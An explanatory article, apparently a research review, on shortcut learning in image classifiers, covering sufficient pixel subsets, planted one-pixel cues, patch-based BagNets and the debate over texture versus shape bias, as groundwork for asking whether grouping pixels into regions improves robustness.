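# Do image classifiers rely on brittle local pixel patterns, and does grouping pixels into regions help?

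## The question and the terms it needs

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and names what it shows, usually from a fixed list of categories. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic with adjustable numbers, called weights, that training on labelled photographs sets. They do well on test photographs, but part of that success can come from cues with little connection to the object, such as the grass under a cow, a trace of file compression or a few pixels that happen to go with one label in the training set. When these cues change, the classifier can give the wrong label.

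Some researchers have proposed dividing an image into regions before classifying it, so that the classifier works from patches of similar colour, parts of objects or whole objects and has less access to stray pixels. The proposal rests on several separate assumptions, each of which could be wrong and needs its own evidence.

### From pixels to a label

A digital colour photograph is a grid of pixels, and each pixel is three numbers that give the strength of red, green and blue. A picture 224 pixels wide and 224 high, a common input size, is therefore 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. If the picture shows a cow in a meadow, none of these numbers indicates which pixels belong to the cow.

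A convolutional network starts by applying small filters to the picture. In the worked example in *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons* (2017), a filter of 5 × 5 pixels covers a block of 5 × 5 × 3 numbers. The network multiplies those 75 numbers by 75 weights, adds up the products, and repeats this with the same weights at every position in the picture. One filter may give high values at vertical edges, and another on patches of green. The next layer applies its own filters to the results, and so on through dozens of layers. A typical network then averages the last layer's values over all positions and multiplies the averages by a final set of weights to get one score per category. The label is the category with the highest score.

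The receptive field of a value in the network is the part of the picture that can affect it. With 3 × 3 filters that move one pixel at a time, the field is 3 pixels wide after one layer, 5 after two and 41 after twenty. Layers that skip positions widen it faster. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2017) showed that this nominal width overstates the real reach. Pixels near the centre of the field reach the output along many paths and pixels at the rim along very few, so influence falls away from the centre in a bell curve. In the paper's simplest case (equal weights, no nonlinear steps), the curve's standard deviation after n layers of k × k filters is √(n(k² − 1)/12). For twenty layers of 3 × 3 filters that is about 3.7 pixels, although the field nominally extends 20 pixels to each side. Training can widen the effective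 field, but a deep network may start out far more local than its design suggests. According to *Translated Skip Connections* (2022), a network whose effective field is too small to cover the relevant area may be unable to do tasks that depend more on an object's shape than on its texture.

The vision transformer, which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, does not use sliding filters. It cuts a picture of H × W pixels into N = HW/P² squares of P × P pixels, so a 224 × 224 picture gives 196 squares of 16 × 16. A learned matrix turns the 768 numbers in each square into a vector, or token, and a second learned vector records the square's position. The model also adds one token that starts with no picture content. In every layer, a step called self-attention updates each token with a weighted sum over all the tokens, with weights set by the similarity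 between tokens. After the last layer, the model computes the category scores from the extra token. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that some parts of the lowest layers already combined squares from across most of the picture, while others combined only nearby squares. A vision transformer can therefore relate a head to a tail in its lowest layers, but a wide receptive field does not guarantee that the trained model will use the whole object.

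*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduces CLIP, which replaces the fixed list of categories with text. CLIP has an image encoder (a convolutional network or a vision transformer) and a text encoder, which produce vectors of the same length. It was trained on 400 million pictures paired with texts, in batches of 32,768 pairs. Training increased the cosine similarity (closeness in direction) between the vectors of matching pictures and texts, and decreased it for mismatched ones in each batch. To classify a picture, the user writes "A photo of a cow.", "A photo of a horse." and so on, and picks the sentence whose vector is closest to the picture's. The best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy on the ImageNet test without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled training pictures, matching a standard convolutional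 network trained on them. CLIP still uses the same kind of image encoder as other classifiers, so the question of whether they rely on local cues applies to it too.

### Why a good test score can hide a shortcut

Developers usually split one collection of photographs at random, train on one part and test on the other, so the test pictures follow the same distribution as the training pictures. If two decision rules give the same label on 99 of every 100 test pictures, their scores differ by at most one percentage point, even if the rules rely on very different features. The collection contains few pictures that would distinguish the rules, such as a cow on a beach.

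Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a simple network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but was reduced to guessing when the positions changed, because it had learned to classify by location. At least three rules fit the training data (shape, location, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller), and testing on similar pictures cannot show which one a network has learned. Nothing in the data favors shape, though people expect the network to learn it. A convolutional network, which applies the same filters everywhere, could not have used location. This gives some hope that changing how a picture enters the model can close off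 a shortcut.

Geirhos and colleagues use the term "shortcut" for a rule of this kind, which does well on test data like the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. In their medical example, a classifier detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did much worse on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and based its predictions largely on that hospital's rate of pneumonia.

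In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) show the same effect at full scale. They gave each ImageNet category its own setting of JPEG compression, the usual method of shrinking photo files, and varied how often a training picture received its category's setting. As this link grew stronger, accuracy rose on test pictures compressed by the same scheme but fell on the original test pictures, so testing only on the matching set would have shown an improvement. The drop was noticeable only when the link was strong, and the link they measured in ImageNet itself is weak (0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1). The experiment therefore demonstrates the mechanism but doesn't measure how much damage it does in practice.

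Classifiers learn shortcuts partly because training changes the weights in proportion to the remaining error. If grass is enough to identify most cows, the error on those pictures soon vanishes, and training then does little to make the model learn about the animal itself. The model instead memorises the few cows on sand. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) gives this explanation for classifiers that learn only to separate labels.

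The field has no agreed formal definition of a shortcut, as *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) proposes one that splits the input into a core part and a spurious part. During training, the spurious part carries information about the label that the core part lacks, and during use it carries none. This is too narrow for the stars and moons, where the network used location even though shape already fixes the label and location adds nothing. The looser definition works better here, in which a shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data, does not define the category, and fails when conditions change. "Spurious" describes a cue whose link to the label holds in the data at hand but not in general.

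### Local patterns, regions and changed conditions

A local pattern is information in a small part of an image that can be used without the rest of the image. Local patterns are not necessarily shortcuts. The stripes on a few square centimetres of zebra hide are local, but they are a good sign of a zebra in any country. Shortcuts are not necessarily local either. In the star-and-moon pictures, the number of white pixels is a shortcut, but it can't be found from any one small patch.

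A region is a set of pixels that a method treats as one unit. It can be the pixels of a cow's head or of the whole cow, a superpixel (a small connected group of similarly coloured pixels), or one of the vision transformer's fixed squares.

Distribution shift is a difference between the images a model was trained on and those it is used on. *WildIng* (2026) uses two sets of photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, one from the African savanna and one from the semi-arid southwestern United States. For a classifier trained on the African photographs and used on the American ones, the vegetation and species are different, and many of the new images are badly lit or blurred night shots. Because so much changes at once, a drop in accuracy alone isn't enough to determine which cue failed.

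An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image's pixels, chosen to make a model err. In the best-known example, reproduced in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a classifier labels a perturbed photo of a panda "gibbon", though a person still sees the same panda. The method, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), computes whether slightly increasing each number in the picture would raise or lower the model's error, then moves each number by the same tiny step ε in the direction that raises it: x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ), where J is the error. Random noise of the same size would rarely fool the model, but this perturbation does because its 150,000 tiny steps all push the error up.

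An adaptive attack is designed with full knowledge of how a defence works. If the defender blurs each photograph before classifying it, an adaptive attacker looks for a perturbation of the panda that still fools the classifier after the blur. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) requires anyone who proposes a defence to attempt such an attack. Even so, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen published defences whose designers had tried adaptive attacks of their own.

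### Four properties of a cue

Much of the confusion in this area comes from conflating four properties of a cue: whether it predicts the label, whether the model uses it, whether people can see it, and whether it still predicts the label when conditions change.

A cue predicts a label in a dataset if the label is more or less common among the pictures that contain the cue than among the pictures in general. Whether a trained model uses that cue is a separate question. *UNMASK* (2026), a study of text classifiers, first lists the attributes that correlate with a label and then tests which of them the model uses. A model can favour a cue that predicts the label less well than another. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) trained a network on pictures of one circle and one square, whose colours each predicted the class with some reliability. When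 the circle had four times the area of the square, the network favoured the circle's colour even though the square's was more reliable, because the circle's size made its colour easier to extract. These pictures are artificial, but in real pictures backgrounds also tend to be larger than the objects in front of them.

Researchers measure a classifier's use of a cue in two ways. Bias is which cue the classifier follows when two conflict. For example, standard networks tend to label a cat's outline filled with elephant skin as an elephant. Reliance is how much accuracy falls after an experimenter removes one cue. A model can have a strong bias towards texture and still lose little accuracy when texture is removed, if it can use shape instead.

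Visibility to people has no bearing on training. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that a tail or an ear is no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive feature, including ones that no person would notice. Their definitions also make survival precise. With labels y of +1 or −1, a feature f is useful if the average of y · f(x) over the data is above zero. It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero after an adversary makes the worst permitted change to every picture. Survival is therefore always relative to a stated change, and a cue that survives fog may still fail under an adversarial attack.

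### The shared benchmarks

Several test collections recur in the literature. Each changes something different, so a gain on one need not carry over to another.

- CIFAR-10 consists of 60,000 tiny colour pictures, 32 × 32 pixels each, in ten categories such as frogs and trucks.
- ImageNet, in its usual form, has 1,000 categories and about 1.3 million training photographs.
- ImageNet-C, from Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, adds 15 kinds of damage, such as noise, blur and weather, to ImageNet's test pictures; *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) counts 75 corruptions, since each kind comes in five strengths.
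- ImageNet-A has 7,500 unaltered photographs in 200 ImageNet categories. Its makers discarded every picture that one particular network, a ResNet-50, labelled correctly, as *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021) recounts. The aim, according to *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021), was to leave out easy pictures, including those that a simple spurious cue would solve.
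- ImageNet-R shows 200 ImageNet categories as paintings, cartoons, toys, sculptures and other renditions.
- ObjectNet has photographs that volunteers and paid workers took to order, with controlled backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints.
- ImageNet-9 sorts pictures into nine broad classes and comes in versions with the background removed or swapped.
- Waterbirds pastes cut-out birds onto scenes of land or water. In training most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land. The usual measure is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever combination of bird and background the model handles worst.

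### The argument in four claims

The case for grouping pixels before classification needs four claims, and it needs all of them.

(1) *Trained classifiers depend on local patterns.* It would count against this claim if ordinary models kept most of their accuracy after experimenters destroyed the local patterns but left the overall shape, or lost most of it after experimenters scrambled the shape but left the patches. Showing that a small patch predicts the label, or that a model built to use only patches scores well, is not enough to support the claim, because both results show only that the data can be classified from local patterns.

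(2) *That dependence causes the failures under changed conditions or attack.* If so, models that rely less on local patterns should fail less often when training data and model size are held equal. If they fail just as often, the dependence is real but something else causes the failures. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) offers a rival explanation for attacks. It distinguishes perturbations that exploit predictive features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots of one particular set of weights. Removing predictive local patterns would not directly fix these bugs.

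(3) *Grouping pixels into regions removes those patterns and keeps what identifies the object.* Grouping may remove only some of the patterns. Averaging the colour within each superpixel removes fine noise but leaves the meadow green, while an object mask (a map of the object's pixels) removes the meadow but leaves all the fur. Grouping may also discard what identifies the object, which would lower accuracy on ordinary pictures. If plain blurring or fixed square blocks bring the same gain as carefully drawn regions, the gain does not come from the regions.

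(4) *The grouping step is itself reliable in such conditions.* Many methods find their regions with another neural network trained on photographs, and there is no obvious reason why that network would be free of the weakness it is meant to fix. Regions that become inaccurate in fog or at night would count against the claim. So would an adaptive attack that targets the region boundaries instead of the classifier, so that the cow's head ends up in the same region as the fence behind it.

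## Decisions that rest on a few pixels

Researchers can test how much of a picture a classifier needs by blanking out pixels until its answer changes. Some well-known networks keep their answer, with 99% confidence, on about two dozen scattered pixels in which people can see nothing recognizable. This is consistent with the first claim, that trained classifiers depend on local patterns, but doesn't prove it, because a network that can answer from a few pixels may not use those pixels when it has the whole picture. Other researchers have therefore added a cue to the training pictures and measured accuracy without it.

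### How to find a sufficient subset

Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, define a sufficient input subset as a minimal set of pixels that alone is enough for a model to reach its decision. Let f(x) be the model's confidence that picture x shows a frog, and let τ be a threshold such as 0.99. For a set S of pixels, let x_S be the picture x with every pixel outside S set to the average value over the dataset. S is sufficient if f(x_S) ≥ τ, and minimal if no smaller subset of S is also sufficient.

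Nobody can try every set, since even a 32 × 32 picture has 2¹⁰²⁴ of them. Backward selection is a cheaper search:

1. Mask one pixel, run the model, note its confidence and put the pixel back. Do this for every pixel still visible.
2. Permanently mask the pixel whose loss left the confidence highest.
3. Repeat until no pixel is left, and record the order of removal.
4. Start from the fully masked picture and put pixels back in reverse order, last removed first, until the confidence reaches τ.

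The pixels now visible form the subset. The search runs to the end because confidence can dip below τ and recover as it masks more pixels. Masking any single pixel in the subset brings the confidence below τ, though the search may have missed a smaller subset. To find more subsets, the user masks the first one and starts again.

This search takes 1,024 + 1,023 + ... + 1 = 524,800 runs of the model on a CIFAR-10 picture and would take about 4 billion on an ImageNet picture 299 pixels wide. For ImageNet, *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2020) therefore uses a faster version, which ranks all the remaining pixels with one gradient calculation and masks 100 at a time. The subsets it finds still pass the threshold but may be larger than necessary.

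### Accuracy on 5% of the pixels

Carter and colleagues ran the exact search on ResNet20, ResNet18 and VGG16, three convolutional networks for CIFAR-10. On pictures that the networks classified with at least 99% confidence, the average sufficient subset was 2.2% to 2.5% of the picture, or 22 to 26 pixels. They then kept the last 5% of pixels to survive the search in every test picture and masked the rest. ResNet18 classified 94.8% of the masked pictures correctly, compared with 95.2% of the full pictures, and all three networks were slightly more confident on average than they were on full pictures. When a random 5% of the pixels was kept instead, the networks' accuracy fell to chance level.

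Four volunteers tried the same task on 100 pictures. They named 19.2% correctly when shown 5% of the pixels, 40.0% when shown 30%, and 68.2% when shown half. Guessing gives 10%, and people score about 94% on full pictures. Carter and colleagues call it "overinterpretation" when a classifier finds strong evidence for a category where people find nothing meaningful.

The gap between people and networks means less than it seems to, because the search picked pixels that suited one ResNet18. Other networks did only a little better than the volunteers. On the first network's subsets, a second ResNet18, trained on the same data from different random starting weights, scored 25.8%, a VGG16 scored 27.5% and a ResNet20 scored 29.2%.

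However, new networks can learn from the remaining pixels. A new ResNet18 trained only on 5% subsets scored 95.0% on the matching test subsets, while one trained and tested on random pixels scored 51.3%. On ImageNet, Inception v3 (another convolutional network) scored 77.2% on full pictures, and a new copy trained and tested on 10% subsets scored 71.4%. Many of the ImageNet subsets lay along the picture's edges. For a photograph of a pizza, the subset was mostly the plate and the table. Carter and colleagues conclude that the benchmarks contain real statistical signals that classifiers exploit but people cannot see.

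### From "sufficient" to "relied on"

These results are weak evidence that classifiers rely on a few pixels, partly because reliance is the accuracy lost when a cue is removed, and a search for sufficient pixels doesn't measure that. Suppose a network answers "frog" whenever it detects either the eye or the skin, so that its confidence is the larger of two separate scores. Carter, Mueller and colleagues analyze a model of this form and show that backward selection returns each group of pixels as its own sufficient subset. Yet masking the eye alone would leave the network's answer unchanged, since the skin is still there.

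The subsets also carry information from the network that chose them. A ResNet20 scores 92.5% on full pictures, but 94.9% when trained and tested on the 5% subsets chosen by a ResNet18, close to the ResNet18's own accuracy. Deleting 95% of a picture adds no information about its subject, so the gain must come from which pixels were kept. A ResNet18 trained on a VGG16's subsets loses accuracy, scoring 92.6% rather than its usual 95.2%. The search keeps whatever supports the first network's prediction, so a second network can learn to infer that prediction from the positions of the remaining pixels as well as their colours. Carter and colleagues don't report a control that keeps the positions but paints every remaining pixel the same colour, which would show how much information the positions carry.

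On ImageNet, Inception v3 reaches 64.5% accuracy when trained and tested on a random 10% of the pixels, only seven points below its accuracy on pixels chosen by the search. A random tenth of a 299 × 299 picture is nearly 9,000 pixels spread over the whole scene, enough to give a coarse view of the object's outline and colours. A network trained on 10% of the pixels could therefore still use global shape.

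Masked pictures are also unlike anything the original networks were trained on, so training did not determine how they should respond to a plain grey square with 51 coloured dots. Backward selection tries half a million masked pictures for every photograph and at each step keeps the one with the highest confidence. Among that many inputs, it may find some that a network happens to classify confidently, much as an adversarial attack does. Carter and colleagues reply that the surviving pixels are unaltered and that new networks generalise from them to test pictures. But the choice of pixels itself leaks the label, which weakens this reply. The pixels' locations are also unreliable. On CIFAR-10, the faster search found subsets near the edges of the picture, but the exact search did not. The results in the plate and the table may therefore partly reflect the search method.

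Carter and colleagues take the failure to transfer between networks as evidence that CIFAR-10 contains many different predictive patterns and that each network happens to learn its own. The failure would be equally expected if the search had exposed quirks in one network's weights that match nothing in the data. Training new networks on the subsets shows that a network can learn such patterns, but not that it does so in ordinary training.

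For each CIFAR-10 network, the whole pictures it classified wrongly had smaller sufficient subsets than those it classified correctly. This was true even though the network was less confident about the wrongly classified pictures, which would normally make their subsets larger. This correlation doesn't show whether the small subsets caused the errors.

The results for the proposed remedies are hard to interpret for the same reason. An ensemble of five ResNet18 networks, which averages their scores, was 0.9 points more accurate than a single network and had larger sufficient subsets. But a subset that has to work for five different networks will naturally be larger, even if none of the five has learned anything more sensible. Input dropout, which blanks each pixel with a probability of 20% in training and in use, also enlarged the subsets. It lowered ResNet18's accuracy on ordinary test pictures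 by one point but raised it from 75.1% to 80.4% on CIFAR-10-C, the corrupted version of the test set. The gain on corrupted pictures is a real improvement however one interprets the subsets, though some of it may have come simply from training on damaged pixels.

### Planting a cue and taking it away

An experimenter who puts the cue into the training pictures knows what it is and can remove it. In *Hiding a plane with a pixel*, Malhotra, Evans and Bowers (2020) enlarged the CIFAR-10 pictures to 224 × 224 and replaced one of the 50,176 pixels in each. Each category had its own average position and colour for that pixel, and individual pictures varied slightly around the average. They then trained two convolutional networks that had been pretrained on ImageNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-101, and tested them in three ways.

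When the pixel was the same as in training, accuracy was nearly perfect. When the pixels were swapped between categories, it fell to chance or below. Accuracy below chance is evidence that the network followed the pixel to the wrong category, because random guessing would be right one time in ten. Without the pixel, accuracy was close to chance, though ResNet-101 did somewhat better than VGG-16. Common ways to prevent overfitting, such as dropout and weight decay, did not change the pattern.

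*The contrasting roles of shape in human vision and convolutional neural networks* (Malhotra and Bowers, 2019), an earlier version of the work, tested whether a network would still use the object features it had learned from other pictures when a diagnostic pixel was present. In one experiment, only three of the ten categories had a diagnostic pixel. VGG-16 learned the other seven from their ordinary content, with nearly 90% accuracy, but classified the three by the pixel alone. In another, the network learned to classify clean CIFAR-10 pictures and then trained on pictures with the pixel. Its accuracy was close to chance when the pixel was removed, so it had lost its earlier ability to classify clean pictures.

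Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022) found in *Feature blindness* that people who learned a new set of images concentrated on shape and overlooked many other cues, including some that were more diagnostic than shape. The convolutional networks, by contrast, followed the statistics of the training images, even after the researchers had pretrained them to prefer shape and frozen all their convolutional layers.

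Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *One-Pixel Shortcut*, altered one pixel per picture to make published photographs useless to anyone who trains a classifier on them without permission. For each CIFAR-10 category, their program considers all 1,024 positions and eight extreme colours (each of red, green and blue fully on or fully off), 8,192 candidates in total. It divides the average size of the change each candidate makes to the category's pictures by the variance of that change, and picks the candidate with the highest result, which favours large, consistent changes. Every training picture in the category gets that pixel, and the test pictures stay clean.

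A ResNet-18 trained this way scored 15.6% on the clean test, against 94.0% after normal training. The pixel left the pictures recognizable, since a normally trained ResNet-18 still classified 99.5% of the altered training pictures correctly. Larger networks were not protected, as networks of one design with 0.37 million to 146 million weights all scored between 14% and 22%. On 100 ImageNet categories at 224 × 224 pixels, ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 76.2% to 9.7%.

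What did help was training that sometimes hid or moved the pixel. Wu and colleagues tried several methods on ResNet-18, with these accuracies on clean test pictures:

| Training method | Normal training pictures | One pixel altered in each |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.0% | 15.6% |
| Cutout (blanks a random square) | 94.8% | 61.7% |
| RandAugment (random distortions of shape and colour) | 94.9% | 71.2% |
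| RandAugment and Cutout | 94.9% | 79.7% |
| Adversarial training, each number changed by at most 8/255 | 82.7% | 11.1% |

Adversarial training, which trains a network on pictures altered to fool it, fails here because it makes only tiny changes to each pixel, while the planted pixel is a large change in one place. If the limit instead applies to the total change (the square root of the summed squares), the attacker can concentrate the whole change in a single pixel. With a limit of 2, more than the largest possible change to one pixel (√3 ≈ 1.73 on a scale from 0 to 1), the network reached 73.7% accuracy despite the planted pixel. It did no better on unaltered training pictures, so this protection lowers ordinary accuracy by about 20 points.

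Malhotra, Evans and Bowers instead replaced the first layer of a convolutional network with fixed edge filters modelled on cells in the visual cortex. The network then relied far less on the diagnostic pixel, but again performed somewhat worse overall.

These experiments establish reliance, which the search for subsets can't, but only for artificial cues that identify the category in essentially every training picture. Natural cues are seldom so reliable. For instance, Stojnić and colleagues measured only a weak link between compression and category in ImageNet. The experiments with planted pixels therefore show what training will do if a dataset contains such a cue, but not how often datasets contain one.

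Most of the networks are also old convolutional designs. Wu and colleagues included two small vision transformers, which fell from 87.5% to 18.2% and from 89.0% to 18.0%, so self-attention alone does not prevent such drops. Carter and colleagues show a sufficient subset from a vision transformer for ImageNet, but only as an illustration. None of these experiments covers CLIP or the large pretrained image encoders of 2025 and 2026, and the results on ImageNet-pretrained networks are only a rough guide to how those models behave.

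### Why training favours such cues

Every altered frog picture still contains the frog's outline, which would predict the label in training as well as the planted pixel does. Networks ignore the outline partly because of simplicity bias, their tendency to learn simple rules before complicated ones. Detecting a planted pixel takes little more than a large weight at one position, while recognising a frog in any pose takes many layers of processing. Hermann and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which networks preferred a cue with a linear relation to the label over a more predictive cue with a nonlinear one. In a related finding, Wu and colleagues compared a ResNet-18 trained with planted pixels to one trained on clean pictures. When training accuracy first reached 90%, the weights of the network trained with planted pixels had changed much less from their starting values. As with the cows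 on grass, once the network has learned the easier cue, little training error remains to make it learn what a frog looks like.

Simplicity is hard to define, however, so Hermann and colleagues instead use a property they can control. They separate a cue's *predictivity*, how often it indicates the right label, from its *availability*, how easily a network can extract it. In their artificial data, each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1, and two hidden cues. Each cue is a number z whose sign usually matches y, and its predictivity is the probability ρ of a match. Each cue enters the input as α · w · z, where w is a random direction and α is the amplification. A larger α makes the cue more available. Passing a cue through random nonlinear layers first makes it less available, because the network has to undo their effect.

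Even the best possible classifier may make some use of a less predictive cue, so shortcut bias is measured by how much more a network relies on that cue than the best classifier would. Networks favoured a cue that was right 85% of the time over one that was right 90% of the time when the less predictive cue was amplified 64 times as strongly. Depth increased the bias, and networks with nonlinear steps had more of it than purely linear ones. This is a concern because nearly every useful image classifier is deep and nonlinear.

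For very wide two-layer networks, and with some approximations, Hermann and colleagues derive the trade-off. A linear network has no bias towards availability. A network with ReLU units, which set negative values to zero, is more sensitive to cue 1 than to cue 2 when

a₁μ₁ > a₂μ₂,

where a is the amplification and μ is the cue's average strength, which fixes its predictivity. A predictivity of 90% corresponds to μ ≈ 1.28 and one of 85% to μ ≈ 1.04. By this formula, the weaker cue gets the upper hand once its amplification is about 1.24 times that of the better one. Real networks are deeper and the approximations are rough, so the number illustrates the rule and shouldn't be read as a forecast.

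A single pixel can fit this account even though Hermann and colleagues found that cues covering more of a picture are more available, because area is only one way to make a cue easy to extract. Wu and colleagues' pixel has an extreme colour and never moves. Clean accuracy averaged 15.6% with this pixel and 50.7% when they chose each category's position and colour at random. It was 85.3% when they kept a fixed colour but let the position vary. All three cues occupy one pixel, but the network learned least about the objects when the pixel stood out most and stayed in place.

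In real photographs, how easily a cue can be extracted is harder to separate from how well it predicts the label. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that the measured availability of a shortcut rose when the researchers strengthened its correlation with the true label. High measured availability can therefore reflect either property or both.

Hermann and colleagues avoided this by directly changing the availability of a natural cue. They trained ResNet-18 on Waterbirds pictures in which the bird predicted the label 99% of the time, and varied how well the background predicted it. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds in the wrong setting fell much further than it would for an optimal classifier. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of background or removing the background's colour restored some of that accuracy. The pattern also appeared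 in networks pretrained on ImageNet.

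## Texture, local shape and global shape

Planted pixels show how training can use an artificial cue, but ordinary photographs contain cues of many sizes. In a picture of a cat, the fur is a texture, a fine, repeated surface structure that looks much the same in any small piece and does not depend on the cat's outline. The edges and contours of features such as the ears and eyes, each a few dozen pixels across, are local shape. Global shape is the outline of the whole cat, which fills most of the frame, and the arrangement of its parts.

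Texture and local shape are local patterns, but global shape is not. The truth of the first claim, that trained classifiers rely on local patterns, therefore depends on which of these cues they use.

### Classifying from small patches alone

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built classifiers that cannot use global shape at all. Their BagNets are versions of ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, with most of the 3 × 3 filters replaced by 1 × 1 filters. This limits the receptive field of the last layer to 9, 17 or 33 pixels. The network turns each patch p into a vector h(p) of 2,048 numbers, and the score for category c is an average over all N patches:

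s_c = (1/N) · Σ_p w_c · h(p)

Here w_c is a set of learned weights. The average does not depend on where the patches are, so a photo of five loose wheels would be stronger evidence for "bicycle" than an ordinary photo of a bicycle.

Classifiers using 33-pixel patches, each about 2% of the picture, ranked the right category in their top five for 87.6% of ImageNet test pictures. With 17-pixel patches they reached 80.5%, matching AlexNet, the network that made deep learning popular for images in 2012. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) reports 70.0% with 9-pixel patches and 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

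Some of the patches that most influenced the BagNets' classifications are reasonable evidence, such as a flamingo's beak. Others are shortcuts. The BagNets often identified the tench, a fish, by fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera.

Since this accuracy alone says little about ordinary networks, Brendel and Bethge also looked for signs of the same strategy in them. In one test they blanked several separate patches δ₁, δ₂, ... of a picture x, one at a time and then all together. If a network only adds up local evidence, its score ℓ must satisfy

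ℓ(x) − ℓ(x + Σδᵢ) = Σ [ℓ(x) − ℓ(x + δᵢ)].

VGG-16 came close to this when the patches were more than about 30 pixels apart. Deeper networks such as ResNet-152 deviated from it more, so they do combine distant parts of a picture.

VGG-16 also kept 79.4% accuracy, down from 90.1%, on pictures scrambled into a texture that people found much harder to recognise. That scrambling method works by matching statistics inside VGG itself and fails for ResNets, so it may flatter VGG. A third test carries over better to other networks. Brendel and Bethge masked the 100 small squares that a BagNet weighted most heavily, about 13% of the picture. This lowered the confidence of ResNet-50, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-169 more than masking the squares chosen by standard methods that had full access to those networks. Ordinary networks evidently use many of the same patches as BagNets, although the deeper ones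 also use relations between them. (Small receptive fields have since found another use, in defences against adversarial patches.)

### When shape and texture disagree

Geirhos and colleagues made pictures in which shape and texture belong to different categories. They started with 160 pictures of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, all of which four standard networks classified correctly. They then used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface statistics of another, to produce 1,280 pictures, such as a cat with elephant skin. Ten people and the four networks sorted these into 16 categories.

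If n_s is the number of answers that match the shape and n_t the number that match the texture, then

shape bias = n_s / (n_s + n_t).

The shape bias calculation excludes pictures whose answer matched neither the shape nor the texture, and pictures whose shape and texture came from the same category. People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. Another ten people still showed a substantial shape bias when told to ignore shape and answer by texture.

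The networks' preference comes largely from training. ResNet-50's shape bias rose to 81% when Geirhos and colleagues trained it on stylised pictures, so its architecture doesn't force it to follow texture. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, got part of the way there with more ordinary changes. They started from the standard practice of training on random crops, which can be as small as 8% of the picture. A crop of that size may contain fur but no recognisable outline, which makes shape a less dependable cue. With central crops instead, ResNet-50's shape bias went from 19.5% to 28.4%, and three other networks moved the same way. Randomly distorting colours, blurring and adding noise raised it further:

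| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias | Shape answers | Texture answers | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.5% | 11.7% | 48.4% | 76.6% |
| Colour distortion, blur and noise | 36.1% | 20.1% | 35.5% | 75.9% |
| The same, with crops of at least 64% | 48.7% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 73.5% |
| The same, stronger and for longer | 62.2% | 38.3% | 23.3% | 71.1% |

Accuracy on hand-drawn sketches rose from 22.4% to 30.5% between the top and bottom rows, but accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by more than five points. Training on ImageNet may encourage networks to use texture, since many of its categories are dog breeds with similar outlines. Hermann and colleagues also trained networks on large letters made of small copies of another letter, and the networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one. The researchers could also recover shape information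 from the later layers of networks that classified by texture, although that information had little influence on the networks' answers.

### Preferring a cue and needing it

A network's shape bias does not measure how much it relies on shape or texture. Suppose a network adds up the evidence for each category and labels an image "cat" whenever the total for "cat" is above 1 and higher than any other total. If texture adds 3 to the matching category and outline adds 2, the network will always label a cat's outline with elephant skin "elephant". But if the fur is removed from a picture of a cat, the outline alone is still enough for the label "cat". The network's bias is therefore entirely towards texture, even though it does not rely on texture to recognise the cat.

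*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) starts from this distinction. It also raises three objections to the cue-conflict pictures themselves, and other work gives some idea of how serious each one is.

Their first objection is that the transferred "texture" includes colour and pieces of contour. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem with the "shape". Networks' shape results correlated with their results on edge drawings, but not with their results on silhouettes. A high shape bias may therefore reflect local shape more than global shape.

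Style transfer also paints the texture over the background, so the picture contains more texture than shape. This objection has good support. Geirhos and colleagues had found that the networks' texture bias was weaker on texture-filled silhouettes against a white background. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that masking the background texture raised ordinary networks' shape scores about as much as training on stylised pictures did on the standard test.

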